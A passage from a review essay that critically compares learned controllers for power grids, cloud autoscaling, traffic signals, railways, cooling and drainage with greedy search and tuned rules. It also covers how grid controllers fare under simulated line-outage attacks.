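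They then changed the activation threshold without retraining the networks. The networks had trained with a threshold of 95%, and without an opponent they gave these results:

| Activation threshold in the test | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 87.3% |
| 99% | 95.8% |

Do-nothing survived 20.9% of the same scenarios. Changing only the threshold in a hand-written rule therefore moved the same networks from slightly worse than doing nothing to nearly as good as greedy search. A low threshold activates the network in many states it never had to handle during training, and each unnecessary switch can make the grid worse. Retraining helps only partly. Networks both trained and run with the 80% threshold survived 45% of scenarios.

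The reconnection rule also matters, but only when lines are being lost. For networks trained with the rule against an opponent, survival fell from 5.7% to 2.5% when the rule was switched off during testing. Greedy search and the networks used the same rules in the main comparison, so the rules do not explain greedy search's lead.

Finally, van der Sar and colleagues combined the settings that had worked best when tested one at a time. Without an opponent, the combined controller survived 96.9%, and the best of its variants reached 98.7%. With an opponent, the combined controller survived 8.6%. These results are below greedy search, even though the researchers chose the settings on the same validation scenarios they used to report the results, which should favour the learned controller.

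### RL2Grid and the rule to stay idle

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) also measured the effect of such rules on larger grids. The researchers worked with several transmission operators, including RTE, to build a set of standard tasks that each last a month of simulated time. In the main experiments, a controller could choose among 50 topology actions. The researchers had picked these by simulating actions for 72 hours and ranking them by how long the grid kept running, so the list already contained a good deal of knowledge about the grid.

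They trained three common algorithms, five times each, with a limit of 48 hours per run. One was PPO. Another, DQN, estimates the future reward of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They ran each algorithm alone, then with a rule that kept it idle below 95% loading, and then with a rule that also used those quiet periods to restore the original layout. Average survival rates at the end of training were:

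| Task | DQN alone | DQN, idle rule | PPO alone | PPO, idle rule | PPO, restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 7% | 86% | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 4% | 14% | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 6% | 17% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 7% | 19% | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule added 79 points to DQN and 25 to PPO. Extra training cannot explain these gains, because the versions with rules needed more computation per step and completed considerably fewer steps before the time limit. The third algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), rose from 17% to 56% with the idle rule but fell back to 16% with the restoring rule, so a plausible rule does not help every network.

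The 99% result seems to depend on both the network and the idle rule. The rule cannot relieve an overload by itself, and if the network never acted either, the combination would be equivalent to the do-nothing baseline, which survived between 10% and 21% in other researchers' tests on 14-bus grids. The network's actions must therefore help. But DQN scored only 7% when it had to decide at every step, which suggests that most of its failures came from needless switching on a healthy grid, which the idle rule prevents.

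An ablation would have settled much of this by keeping the idle rule and replacing the network with either a random pick from the 50 actions or a greedy search over them. Marchesini and colleagues report neither version, and their results tables have no row for do-nothing or greedy search on any task. The 99% is good evidence that PPO, the idle rule and a carefully chosen action list can run this small grid together, but it leaves open whether PPO chooses better than a one-step search through that list would.

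The missing baselines matter even more on the larger grids, where no method in the table passed 29%, or about eight days of a month. The learned controllers have achieved something if the do-nothing baseline survives 5% of those scenarios, but very little if it survives 25%. Reinforcement learning in general may also be able to score higher than this. The time limit was short for grids of this size, and Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that some algorithms did worse than expected even after tuning. They also chose a discount factor of 0.9, at which a reward 22 steps ahead counts for only about a tenth of an immediate one. With five-minute steps, 22 steps is less than two hours, which is short for a controller whose main advantage is supposed to be planning.

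PPO did poorly in two other experiments in the study. In the first, controllers adjusted generators instead of topology, and PPO survived 17% on the smallest grid and no more than 25% on the others. In the second, the researchers trained a version of PPO with explicit penalties for overloads and unmet demand. This version struggled to run even the 14-bus grid and overloaded its lines more severely than the versions without penalties. The researchers suspect that the extra constraints made the training problem too hard.

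### What greedy search costs in time

Supporters of learning can argue that greedy search does well mainly because the test grids are small. Greedy search simulates each action, so its decision time grows with the number of actions. In timings by van der Sar and colleagues on the 14-bus grid, it took about 370 milliseconds per decision with 133 actions, or roughly 2.8 milliseconds per action, while PPO took about 2 milliseconds per decision. At the same speed, simulating all 66,810 substation actions of the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes on a single processor, and each simulation would probably be slower on the larger grid.

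Greedy search takes three minutes where the network takes 2 milliseconds, but that still fits within a five-minute step. The simulations are independent, so an operator could also spread them over many processors. The network's speed matters more in comparison with the cautious variant of greedy search, which would need half an hour to check every action against the loss of ten lines.

Shortening the action list is the easiest way to speed up greedy search, but the effect on quality depends on the conditions. Van der Sar and colleagues cut the list to 73 actions, and survival without an opponent was still 99.7%, at 210 milliseconds per decision. With only nine actions, which earlier researchers had picked because they produced desirable topologies, a decision took 32 milliseconds and survival fell to 52%. Against the opponent, the same nine actions did slightly better than the full list,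 with survival of 9.9% compared with 9.6%. A list that works well in one kind of scenario can therefore be a poor choice for another, and computing time does not indicate which scenarios a list suits.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried to keep most of the quality of greedy search without simulating every action. Their controller is the hazard-gated design mentioned earlier. They first simulated many actions in dangerous states and trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading that would follow each one. During operation, this predictor replaces the simulator:

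1. When a line comes too close to its limit, the predictor estimates the risk R(a) of every allowed action a, meaning the highest line loading one step later.
2. The controller keeps the K actions with the lowest predicted risk. K was 64 on the 14-substation grid and 512 on the larger ones.
3. A second network, trained with PPO, gives each of these actions a score ℓ(a).
4. The controller picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(ℓ(a) − βR(a)/τ).

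The "Gibbs prior" in the title is the term containing R(a), which makes an action exponentially less likely as its predicted risk rises. The constants β and τ set how much weight predicted risk has relative to the second network's score. With a large β, the controller behaves much like greedy search with an approximate simulator, and with β at zero, it follows the second network's scores within the shortlist.

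Dogoulis and Cordy compared the controller with plain PPO and with a stronger reference on each grid. The reference was greedy search on the two smaller grids and, on the largest, a version of a 2023 competition winner that used only topology actions.

| Test grid | Steps survived by PPO (of 2,017) | Steps survived by the new controller | Its reward as a share of the reference's | Its decision time and the reference's, per step |
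|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 | 2,017 | 100% | 0.03 and 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 1,391 | 1,774 | 95% | 0.9 and 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 113 | 435 | 62% | 32 and 81 ms |

On the 36-substation grid, the controller kept about 95% of the greedy strategy's reward with a two-hundredth of the computation, which is the strongest evidence here that learning can save time. On the 118-substation grid, the competition entry survived 718 steps, compared with 435 for the new controller. Part of that gap arises because the simulator allows up to three substation changes per step on this grid, while Dogoulis and Cordy limited their controller to one action.

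The evidence is weak, however, because Dogoulis and Cordy tested only five one-week scenarios per grid. On the 14-substation grid, both greedy search and the new controller completed all five, but a controller that fails in 45% of weeks would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. The study has no do-nothing baseline, so it is unclear how hard the five weeks were. Dogoulis and Cordy also call greedy search an "oracle", which overstates its ability, since it looks only one step ahead.

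The average decision times probably include the many steps at which the controller stayed idle, since greedy search could hardly simulate 209 actions in 0.19 milliseconds. An operator would want to know the delay when the grid is in danger, which must be much longer.

### Looking further than one step

Faster computers help much less with greedy search's other weakness, which is that it looks only one action ahead. At the speed above, simulating every sequence of two actions on the 14-bus grid would take about a minute and a half, and simulating every sequence of three would take more than four hours. A controller that plans by simulation therefore has to choose which sequences to try.

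In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) did this with a method modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates an action, then possible follow-up actions, and mostly explores the branches that have looked promising so far. A neural network can guide it towards good branches. Zetto and colleagues allowed up to 250 simulations per step, not many more than the 203 actions a one-step search would have to try on their version of the 14-bus grid.

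The best controller survived 98.4% of the steps. A well-tuned PPO controller with supporting rules survived 91.8%, and the do-nothing baseline survived 10.5%. A plain DQN controller survived 1.1%, about a tenth as long as doing nothing. These are peak scores from training, so they probably overstate how well the learned controllers perform. The scores for the two leading methods are averages over four runs.

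Unfortunately, the main comparison omits greedy search, which survived 96% and 100% in the two earlier studies of 14-bus grids without an opponent. The 98.4% falls between those results but cannot be compared with them directly. The conditions must have differed, because do-nothing survived only about half as long here as in the other studies. Planning further ahead can add little on a grid where one-step search already survives nearly every scenario. The setting with an opponent, where greedy search lasted less than a tenth of the time, would be a much better test of planning ahead.

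Zetto and colleagues also tested variants of their design, and the results suggest that most of its performance comes from the search. A version with no learned guidance peaked at 89.5%, only three points below the standard version's 92.8%. Replacing the standard reward with one point for every step survived gave a larger gain than the guidance did and produced the 98.4%. (Van der Sar and colleagues had found that the choice of reward made little difference to PPO.) Training took about 40 million steps, compared with about 100,000 for the PPO controller.

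The main evidence on larger grids comes from the tree search that won the 2022 competition on 118 substations. The same team had come third in 2021 with an earlier version that kept the full action list. For 2022 the team used brute-force simulation to cut the list to 2,000 actions and added an optimiser for the generators, which the controller used when switching alone could not relieve an overload. The runner-up used no learning, but it simulated 314 topology actions and also had an optimiser, so we cannot tell from the ranking how much of the winner's lead came from looking further ahead.

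## Comparisons with well-tuned rules in other infrastructure

Greedy search on a test grid is a baseline researchers built for their own experiments. Engineers already run cloud computing and building cooling on rules, so a learned controller there has to beat a baseline with a practical record. Several 2026 simulation studies make this comparison, and a few also estimate how much room for improvement the best rule leaves.

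### Computing capacity

An online service usually runs as several identical copies, and a controller decides how many. Users wait if there are too few copies, and the owner pays for idle machines if there are too many. Zhang and colleagues simulated this task in RLScale-Bench, a benchmark modelled on Kubernetes, which is widely used to run such services. Every 15 seconds the controller can add or remove up to two copies, keeping the total between one and ten. A run lasts an hour, or 240 decisions. A violation occurs when the slowest 5% of requests take more than half a second or more than 5% of requests fail.

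The baseline is the standard Kubernetes rule:

new number of copies = current number × (processor load ÷ 70%), rounded up

Four copies at 90% load become six, because 4 × 90 ÷ 70 is 5.1. Zhang and colleagues trained six algorithms with five seeds each, always on demand that drifts at random, and then tested the 30 controllers on six demand patterns. With five runs per pattern for the rule and for a random controller, this makes 240 runs. The table compares the rule with PPO and SAC, two of the better algorithms:

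| Demand | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: SAC | Extra cost of PPO | Extra cost of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random drift | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| Sudden tripling | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

The rule is the better choice on the first three patterns. On bursty demand, PPO cuts violations by 54% at 24% higher cost, which could be worthwhile for a business that loses customers when its site slows down. No learned controller had fewer violations than the rule when demand suddenly tripled, although the paper's abstract also lists this as a case where learning helps.

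One algorithm, DDPG, cost less than the rule on every pattern. All five of its controllers ran a single copy regardless of demand, and Zhang and colleagues exclude it from the cost ranking because of its violations. They attribute such failures to the step that converts a continuous output into a whole number of copies. The conversion cannot be the whole explanation, because SAC used it too and had the fewest violations on drifting and bursty demand.

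The rule's 70% target is "calibrated" only in that it is the usual production setting. Zhang and colleagues did not tune it for these demand patterns or report a run with a lower target. A target of about 56% would keep roughly a quarter more copies running, at about the same cost as PPO on bursty demand, and the spare copies would absorb some of the bursts. Without that run, we can't tell whether PPO learned to anticipate bursts or just ran more copies.

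The learned controllers were also at a disadvantage. They trained for only 50,000 decisions, about 208 simulated hours, and never saw five of the six patterns, whereas an operator would train on its own traffic. But even on drifting demand, the one pattern used in training, PPO cost more than the rule and had slightly more violations.

The violation counts also have a problem. One DDPG figure is 989, which is impossible if the study counted decisions in a run of 240. It may have counted seconds, or added up several runs. The 54% survives either way, provided the study counted the same way for every controller, but the practical verdict may not. In the training reward, one violation costs as much as running 100 copies for one step. If the rule's 30 violations are decisions, PPO wins easily on bursty demand at these prices. If they are seconds, the rule has two bad decisions and PPO about one,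 and the two controllers come out roughly even. (The dollar costs don't match the stated price either, though their ratios are consistent with the number of copies running.)

### Traffic signals

Max-pressure is the strongest simple rule for traffic signals. At each update, it takes every permitted movement through a junction, subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter it, and multiplies the difference by the rate at which vehicles can pass. It then adds up the results for each group of movements that can have green together and gives green to the group with the highest total. Suppose vehicles can pass at the same rate in both directions. If 12 cars are waiting to go north and 4 are queuing beyond the junction, the difference is 8. If 10 are waiting to go east and 9 are queuing beyond, the difference is 1, so north goes first.

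*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) sets out a proof that, roughly, max-pressure can keep average queues from growing without limit if any signal controller can. The rule needs no forecast of demand. The original proof assumes that a road can hold any number of cars, and it gives no guarantee about delay, since a stable queue can still be long.

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, compared max-pressure with five learned controllers on a simulated grid of 16 junctions and on a 21-junction model of Ingolstadt in Germany. Stopped vehicles blocked lanes in every scenario. These are average travel times in seconds for some of the controllers:

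| Controller | Grid, mild incidents (first scenario) | Grid, long road closure | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 292.0 | 348.9 | 332.8 |
| Max-pressure | 162.1 | 282.1 | 309.5 |
| IDQN (learned) | 152.4 | 572.5 | 307.9 |
| MPLight (learned) | 160.7 | 233.4 | 339.5 |
| Planner with a learned traffic model | 139.4 | 207.8 | 232.8 |

MPLight beat max-pressure in all five grid scenarios, by 1 to 4 seconds in four of them and by 49 seconds in the road closure, but on Ingolstadt it was slower than a fixed timer. IDQN had the best result of the five learned controllers on Ingolstadt, less than two seconds ahead of max-pressure, but it was far slower than the timer in the grid's road closure. None of the five beat max-pressure on both networks, even though the comparison favoured them. Nguyen and colleagues trained each one with and without incidents and reported whichever version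 did better in the test. They also tested only one trained controller per method, so IDQN's poor result in the road closure might be partly due to an unlucky random seed.

The planner in the last row uses model predictive control, with a neural network as its traffic model, rather than reinforcement learning. It had the lowest travel time in every scenario. Part of its lead comes from better sensors, which on Ingolstadt let it count cars queuing beyond the short turning lanes. When Nguyen and colleagues gave max-pressure the same counts, its travel time fell by 41 seconds, more than half the gap, but the planner was still 13% faster. The neural network also helped substantially. In a smaller set of runs, replacing it with a conventional calibrated traffic model raised the planner's travel time by 31%.

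Max-pressure can be a weak baseline. At the single simulated junction in *LightSim* (2026), the average delay was 1.09 seconds under max-pressure, 0.67 under a fixed timer, and zero under PPO and DQN. Outperforming max-pressure is weak evidence for a learned controller at a junction where a fixed timer also outperforms it.

### Railway rescheduling

In railway rescheduling, the main competitor to reinforcement learning is a planning program. Much of the research uses Flatland, a simulator from the Swiss Federal Railways in which trains cross a grid of track to reach their stations. Trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on block the line permanently. Random breakdowns also disrupt any plan.

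*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning team's program, which put the trains in order of priority and found each one the shortest path that avoided the paths already reserved. It then repeatedly replanned small groups of trains and kept any change that saved time. When a train broke down, the program replanned only the trains that would later use the same switches and crossings. It brought 98.6% of trains to their stations, compared with 78.5% for the best learned entry. The total scores, 297.5 and 214.2, partly reflect how many test cases each entry got through in eight hours. Per case, the planner averaged about 0.82 out of 1 and the learned entry 0.64.

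In 2021 the best planner scored 141.0 and the best learned entry 27.9. This gap looked even wider, but the low score probably reflects an early exit, because each test case was worth at most one point and a team could reach the next stage only if enough of its trains arrived. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues later trained a controller that scored 125.3 under largely the same conditions, between the second- and third-placed planners (*Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, 2022). It scored this well because its network suited branching tracks, it could see much further down the line, and it was trained in stages with more and more trains. But only 66% of its trains arrived, compared with 88% for the winner.

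In the more recent *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) found that a learned controller outperformed the 2020 winners' planner except in light traffic. They trained one network to decide when a train should depart and another to route it, and reran the planner as a baseline, with 50 simulated episodes at each of five traffic levels. With 7 or 10 trains, the planner got the most trains to their destinations. With 80 trains, the learned controller got about half to their destinations, and no more than 5% ended up deadlocked. Replacing either network with a greedy rule made the results worse in dense traffic. Much of the benefit seems to come from holding trains back at the station.

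It's less clear that the planner performed as well as it could. Castagna and colleagues ran every train at the same speed, which shortened the episodes and put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with 46 at mixed speeds. They acknowledge that the planner did worse than in its original tests and attribute this to the speed setting. Yet trains in the 2020 competition also moved at a single speed, so the tighter schedule may matter more. They also associate the planner with deadlocks, whereas the original used a recovery rule that guarantees every train arrives eventually. Since the planner lost this guarantee when it was rerun, the rerun needs checking before anyone counts the planner's defeat. The learned controller was itself trained to imitate the better results of a tree search, so planning also contributed to its success.

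### Cooling and drainage

Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, asked how much a perfect controller could gain over a good rule before asking how much a learned one did gain. They simulated four cooling problems for an office building in Brisbane and trained SAC on each. For three of the problems they also calculated a near-optimal result, either by trying every setting each hour or by planning with perfect knowledge of the weather and the building's demand. The table gives savings relative to a fixed setting or, in the last row, to a plant without storage:

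| Task | Best rule | Learned controller | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the building before prices rise | 12.0% | 5.6% | not calculated |
| Choosing chillers and condenser temperature | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Setting the chilled-water temperature | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Charging and emptying a cold-water tank | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% |

In the second and third tasks, the learned controller performed as well as the near-optimal reference, but this made little difference because at most 1.3% was left to gain, about the size of the modelling error. In the third task, a fixed temperature did slightly better than two common adjustment rules, so a researcher who compared SAC only with those rules would have credited learning with a gain that keeping the temperature fixed would also achieve.

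The cold-water tank is the clearest case here of learning beating a tuned rule. The controller learned to fill the tank around midday, when solar power makes electricity cheap, which neither rule did. But its advantage over the better rule was only 1.5 points out of a possible 11.1. It also barely reduced the plant's peak demand (275 kW, compared with 279 kW without a tank), while the rule cut the peak to 209 kW. The electricity bill includes a charge for the week's highest hour of demand, and the controller never learned to connect its earlier choices with that hour. A second training seed saved only 4.0%, less than the rule. Zhao and colleagues trained two seeds per task and tested on one week, so one controller's win is weak evidence for the method.

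A hand-tuned rule easily outperformed the learned controller on the pre-cooling task. The rule holds the building at 22 °C when power is cheap and at 25 °C when it is expensive. The learned controller found the same strategy but applied it too weakly, perhaps because it could only partly observe how much cold the walls and floors had stored.

Existing rules for urban drainage can be weak. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten real rainstorms over a Chinese city whose sewer pumps switch on when water in a tank reaches a set level. Under this rule, flooding and sewer overflows totalled about 1.17 million cubic metres. Model predictive control reduced the total to 0.17 million. A language model that used engineers' operating advice and official rain warnings reduced it to 0.26 million, largely by starting the pumps before the rain.

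Tian and colleagues did not test a learned controller, but their figures show why comparing one only with the incumbent could mislead. A learned controller that halved the incumbent's overflow would look impressive but still spill more than three times as much as the predictive controller. The predictive controller was an ideal that knew the state of the whole sewer network and needed over 1,000 seconds for each ten-minute decision. The language model's result is a more practical warning, because an engineer could probably write "start pumping when a rain warning arrives" as an ordinary rule and recover some of the same gain.

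### Rules written by coding agents

Researchers have been able to excuse weak baselines because tuning a good rule takes an expert's time. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, are making that excuse harder to accept. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, gave such agents 13 simulated fluid-control tasks, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder or calming waves on a thin film of liquid. None of these tasks involves infrastructure.

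The agent wrote a short control program, ran it in the simulator, read the results and revised it. It had the same number of simulated steps as the learned controllers. Garnier and colleagues did not allow it to train a neural network, look at hidden variables or change the simulator. The agent's best rule beat the best of three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in 8 tasks, tied in 2 and lost in 3. The language model cost about $12 per task with the main agent, OpenAI's Codex.

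Engineers can read the resulting rules. The rule for the liquid film measures the shape of an approaching wave, waits 11 steps and then pushes against it with a jet. The delay roughly matches the time the wave takes to arrive. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the rule's structure and adjusted a few constants, including the delay, which it shortened to 8 steps. After about 500 simulated episodes, the adjusted rule also beat the best learned controller.

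Written rules can still fit their test conditions too closely. A rule for the cylinder did badly when Garnier and colleagues moved it unchanged to a flow with a higher Reynolds number (roughly, faster or less viscous), and it recovered only after more search. These rules therefore need the same separate test scenarios as a neural network. Average scores on seven of the tasks also varied with the choice of agent, from 0.50 for Gemini to 1.13 for Codex. But anyone able to train a learned controller in a simulator can probably produce this baseline too, and I expect infrastructure tasks with a fast simulator to be the easiest place to try it.

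### When learning tends to add value

A learning project is worthwhile only if the best simple rule leaves room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues' hourly search took only minutes of computation, and it would have shown in advance that two of their four tasks weren't worth such a project. In the tank task, by contrast, about 11% of the best rule's cost could still have been saved.

The larger gains appear where a decision now changes what is possible later, as with a storage tank, a crowded railway or a grid that keeps losing lines. De Mol and colleagues' grid results fit this pattern, since their learned coordinator had a large lead over greedy search only when an opponent was present. The controller also needs to observe whatever carries over and to get feedback often enough to learn from it. With pre-cooling, the controller probably could not observe what carried over, and with the weekly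 peak charge, feedback came too rarely.

A rule that reacts to current measurements will do well when demand changes slowly, because those measurements already contain most of the information it needs. Anticipation can help more with sudden changes, if they follow a pattern that a controller can learn. The bursty demand in RLScale-Bench may be such a case, but a rule with more spare capacity might do as well. Learned controllers are riskier in rare, severe events. In the same road closure, MPLight beat max-pressure by its largest margin and IDQN lost to it by its largest margin. IDQN was also much slower than max-pressure in one of the four milder scenarios, but it was faster in the other three, so an operator who had tested it only on those three would have had no warning that it could do badly.

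When engineers have a good model and enough time to plan with it, planning is usually the method to beat. It won both Flatland competitions by a clear margin. The case for learning is stronger when planning is too slow or the model is poor, but even then learning may be more useful for improving the model than for choosing actions, as it was on the streets of Ingolstadt.

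## Tests under simulated attacks

Real grids lose lines to storms, faults and sabotage, so several research groups have tested learned controllers under simulated attack. Their results depend heavily on which attacks the test allows and how those attacks are selected. In de Mol and colleagues' experiments on the 14-bus grid, adding a random opponent affected survival more than the choice between greedy search and the learned controllers did.

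### What an attack set contains

A fixed attack set specifies, before the test begins, which components the grid can lose, how many at once, for how long and how often. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the set for one track of the second 2020 L2RPN competition. The opponent could disconnect any one of ten lines on the 36-substation grid for four hours, once every 24 hours. The organisers chose lines that are also disconnected for maintenance, so competitors' controllers had already encountered these outages.

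An attack can begin at any of the day's 288 steps, so this small set allows 2,880 different attacks on the first day and around 10²⁴ sequences over a week. Researchers choose among them in several ways:

- They can write down particular attacks in advance and run every controller through the same ones. The comparison is fair but covers only the attacks on the list.
- A random opponent draws attacks from the set. The competition's opponent picked a random time each day and favoured lines that were carrying more than their usual load. Over 24 test weeks it could attack at most 168 times, or about 17 times per line.
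- An exhaustive test tries every attack of some limited kind, such as the loss of each single line at a given moment. It cannot miss a dangerous line, but it becomes unaffordable once the order and timing of several losses matter.
- A learned adversary is a second program, which researchers train to find the attacks that do a particular controller the most harm. Its reward is usually the controller's reward with the sign reversed.

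If a learned adversary causes a blackout, the controller certainly has a weakness, but if the adversary fails, a better one might still succeed. The controller's score against a learned adversary is therefore an upper limit on its score against the worst attacks in the set.

### A competition winner against a learned adversary

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained adversaries against the winners of both 2020 competitions. An adversary could disconnect a line once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours, and could choose from about a sixth of the lines. The ten test scenarios lasted up to 864 steps, or three days. These are the average numbers of steps each winner survived:

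| Attacks | Winner of the first 2020 competition | Winner of the second 2020 competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 35 | 7 |

The two controllers ran on different versions of the grid, so their columns are not comparable. The first winner lasted two and a half days on average without attacks, under five hours when lines went out at random, and about three hours against the learned adversary. The learned adversary made a much bigger difference to the second winner, which completed every attack-free scenario and lasted almost nine hours under random attacks, but only 35 minutes on average against the learned adversary. Testing the second winner with only random attacks would have greatly overstated how well it copes with a deliberate attacker.

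Pan and colleagues also tested each adversary on controllers it had not trained against. The controller that came third in the first competition survived 186 steps against its own adversary, but only 98 against the one trained on the winner. Its own adversary had therefore missed attacks that were nearly twice as damaging. An adversary trained on a weak controller was a poor test of the winner, which survived 444 steps against it but only 18 against its own adversary. (The 18 is lower than the 35 above because this experiment kept the worst of three runs.) Researchers who report good results against a learned adversary therefore need to show that the adversary was strong.

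The study then used the adversaries for training. Pan and colleagues took the first winner, trained it further under one type of attack, and tested it under all of them. Each entry below is again in steps survived:

| Attacks in the extra training | No attacks | Random | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
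| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random attacks did not help the controller withstand the learned adversary. It survived 24 steps (standard error 8), compared with 46 (standard error 10) for the original controller, a drop that could be due to chance. Training against the learned adversary raised survival to 333 steps. The resulting controller also performed best against random attacks and without attacks, so what it learned was useful beyond that one adversary.

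Even so, 333 steps cover only 28 hours of a three-day scenario. The retrained controller also appears to have faced the same adversary in testing as in training. Pan and colleagues kept that adversary fixed while the controller improved, and left alternating rounds of training to future work. A new adversary trained against the improved controller might find other weaknesses.

### Whether any controller could have saved the grid

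Survival of 35 steps could mean that the controller is weak or that no action could have prevented a blackout. Pan and colleagues report no results for do-nothing or greedy search under attack. Their scoring scale uses do-nothing as its zero point, but only on a grid without attacks. They removed lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, which excludes the most obviously hopeless attacks. The remaining targets could still include lines whose loss starts an unstoppable cascade a few steps later.

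The retrained controller provides a partial reference for the first winner. It lasted about seven times as long as the original against the same adversary, so many of the original's early failures must have been avoidable. The study has no such reference for the second winner's seven steps.

If greedy search had lasted 300 steps under the same attacks, an operator would have had a simple alternative and good reason to doubt the learned controller. The result would reflect the grid and the attack set more than the controller if greedy search had also failed within an hour.

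An adversary trained against a learned controller may be unusually weak against greedy search, because the two strategies leave the grid in different states. A fair comparison therefore needs one test in which every strategy faces the same attacks, and another in which each strategy faces an adversary trained against it. These adversaries should have the same attack set and amount of training.

### Being ready for a loss and recovering from one

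Omnes and colleagues included simple baselines, one of which did surprisingly well. They tested whether controllers that score well under attack also keep the grid N-1 secure. At every step of 24 week-long scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines. They gave a line one point if its loss would overload nothing and zero otherwise.

They then weighted the points so that the most dangerous losses counted most. With the lines in order from worst to best, the weight of line j was

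w = exp(−λ(j − 1) ÷ (n − 1))

where n is the number of lines. They chose λ so that the worst 20% of losses carried 95% of the total weight. With ten lines, this means that a single dangerous line costs the controller about 78% of its score and a second brings the loss to 95%. The measure is therefore close to asking whether the grid is fully N-1 secure, though it still gives a little credit for a near miss.

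The competition winner scored highest in almost all scenarios. Two other top entries did about as well as a baseline that only reconnects lines, although on the competition's own scale, with the opponent active, they had scored 52 and 45, compared with 11 for the baseline.

Omnes and colleagues suggest that the two entries rely on responding after a line is lost, which their measure doesn't capture because it checks for overloads before the controller can act. The baseline may also benefit from keeping every available line in service, while a controller that splits substations to relieve an existing overload can give up some of that protection. Both measures are useful to an operator, since a grid that depends on a quick response is vulnerable if the controller and a line fail at the same time.

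Losing any one of the ten lines the opponent could cut was less likely to cause an overload under the winner than under the reconnecting baseline. But the grid has 59 lines, and competitors knew during training which ten could be cut, so the result doesn't show how prepared the winner was to lose any of the other 49.

### Every combination of lost lines

Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested far more combinations. They started a 14-bus grid with every possible set of one to five of its 20 lines missing, and raised demand by 25%. An opponent then attacked at every step, aiming at heavily loaded lines. Their controller had two networks, one for normal conditions and one that took over when a line came close to its limit. The do-nothing baseline faced the same attacks. The average survival scores, apparently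 out of 100, were:

| Lines missing at the start | Combinations | Do-nothing | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70.20 | 95.10 |
| 2 | 190 | 37.45 | 98.97 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 15.28 | 99.05 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 4.56 | 99.13 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.93 | 99.11 |

The do-nothing column shows that the conditions were severe, which the controller's scores alone would not show. The learned controller's results are hard to believe, because the controller does slightly better with five lines missing than with one, even though each missing line leaves it fewer ways to route power.

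The grid's layout makes the figures more puzzling. In the standard 14-bus network, one generator is attached by a single line, and losing that line ends the scenario. A quarter of all five-line combinations include that line, so no controller should average much above 75. Peter and Korkali used a slightly modified network, which may not have this weak point. The controller may also have been able to restore the missing lines almost at once. In that case, the natural baseline would be a rule that reconnects lines, but the study includes neither that rule nor greedy search.

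### Lost generators with batteries beside them

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates attacks that force several generators to cut their output. A learned controller then uses batteries to bring voltages and line flows back within limits. The paper reports that the controller met every limit in every test on 30-bus and 57-bus systems. However, it mentions both 5,000 and 500 unseen test scenarios, and the evidence is much stronger if the larger number is correct.

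The attack could reach only generators that shared a bus with a battery, so the controller could supply power at the same buses where the attack removed it. The 30-bus system had five batteries and the 57-bus system had four, and the attack could cut the equivalent of four generators' full output. Each battery could supply between 30 and 80 megawatts and held 1,000 megawatt-hours. Starting at 90% charge, it could run at 80 megawatts for about 11 hours if allowed to empty completely.

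The controller also had unusually complete information about the grid. It received accurate readings of the voltage at every bus, the net power entering or leaving it, and the charge of every battery, even though the study presents the attacks as cyberattacks, which might also falsify readings. With so much information, a simple rule might do well: when a generator's output drops, discharge the battery beside it by the same amount. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues did not test such a rule.

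The paper also has no do-nothing baseline, so we can't tell how many of the test scenarios needed any action. In the one attack it shows in detail, the lowest of the three plotted voltages fell from 1.01 to 0.97 of its nominal value. The permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05, so doing nothing would also have met the voltage limits on those three buses. Line flows rose much more, in one case to about 252 megawatts, so the batteries probably helped there.

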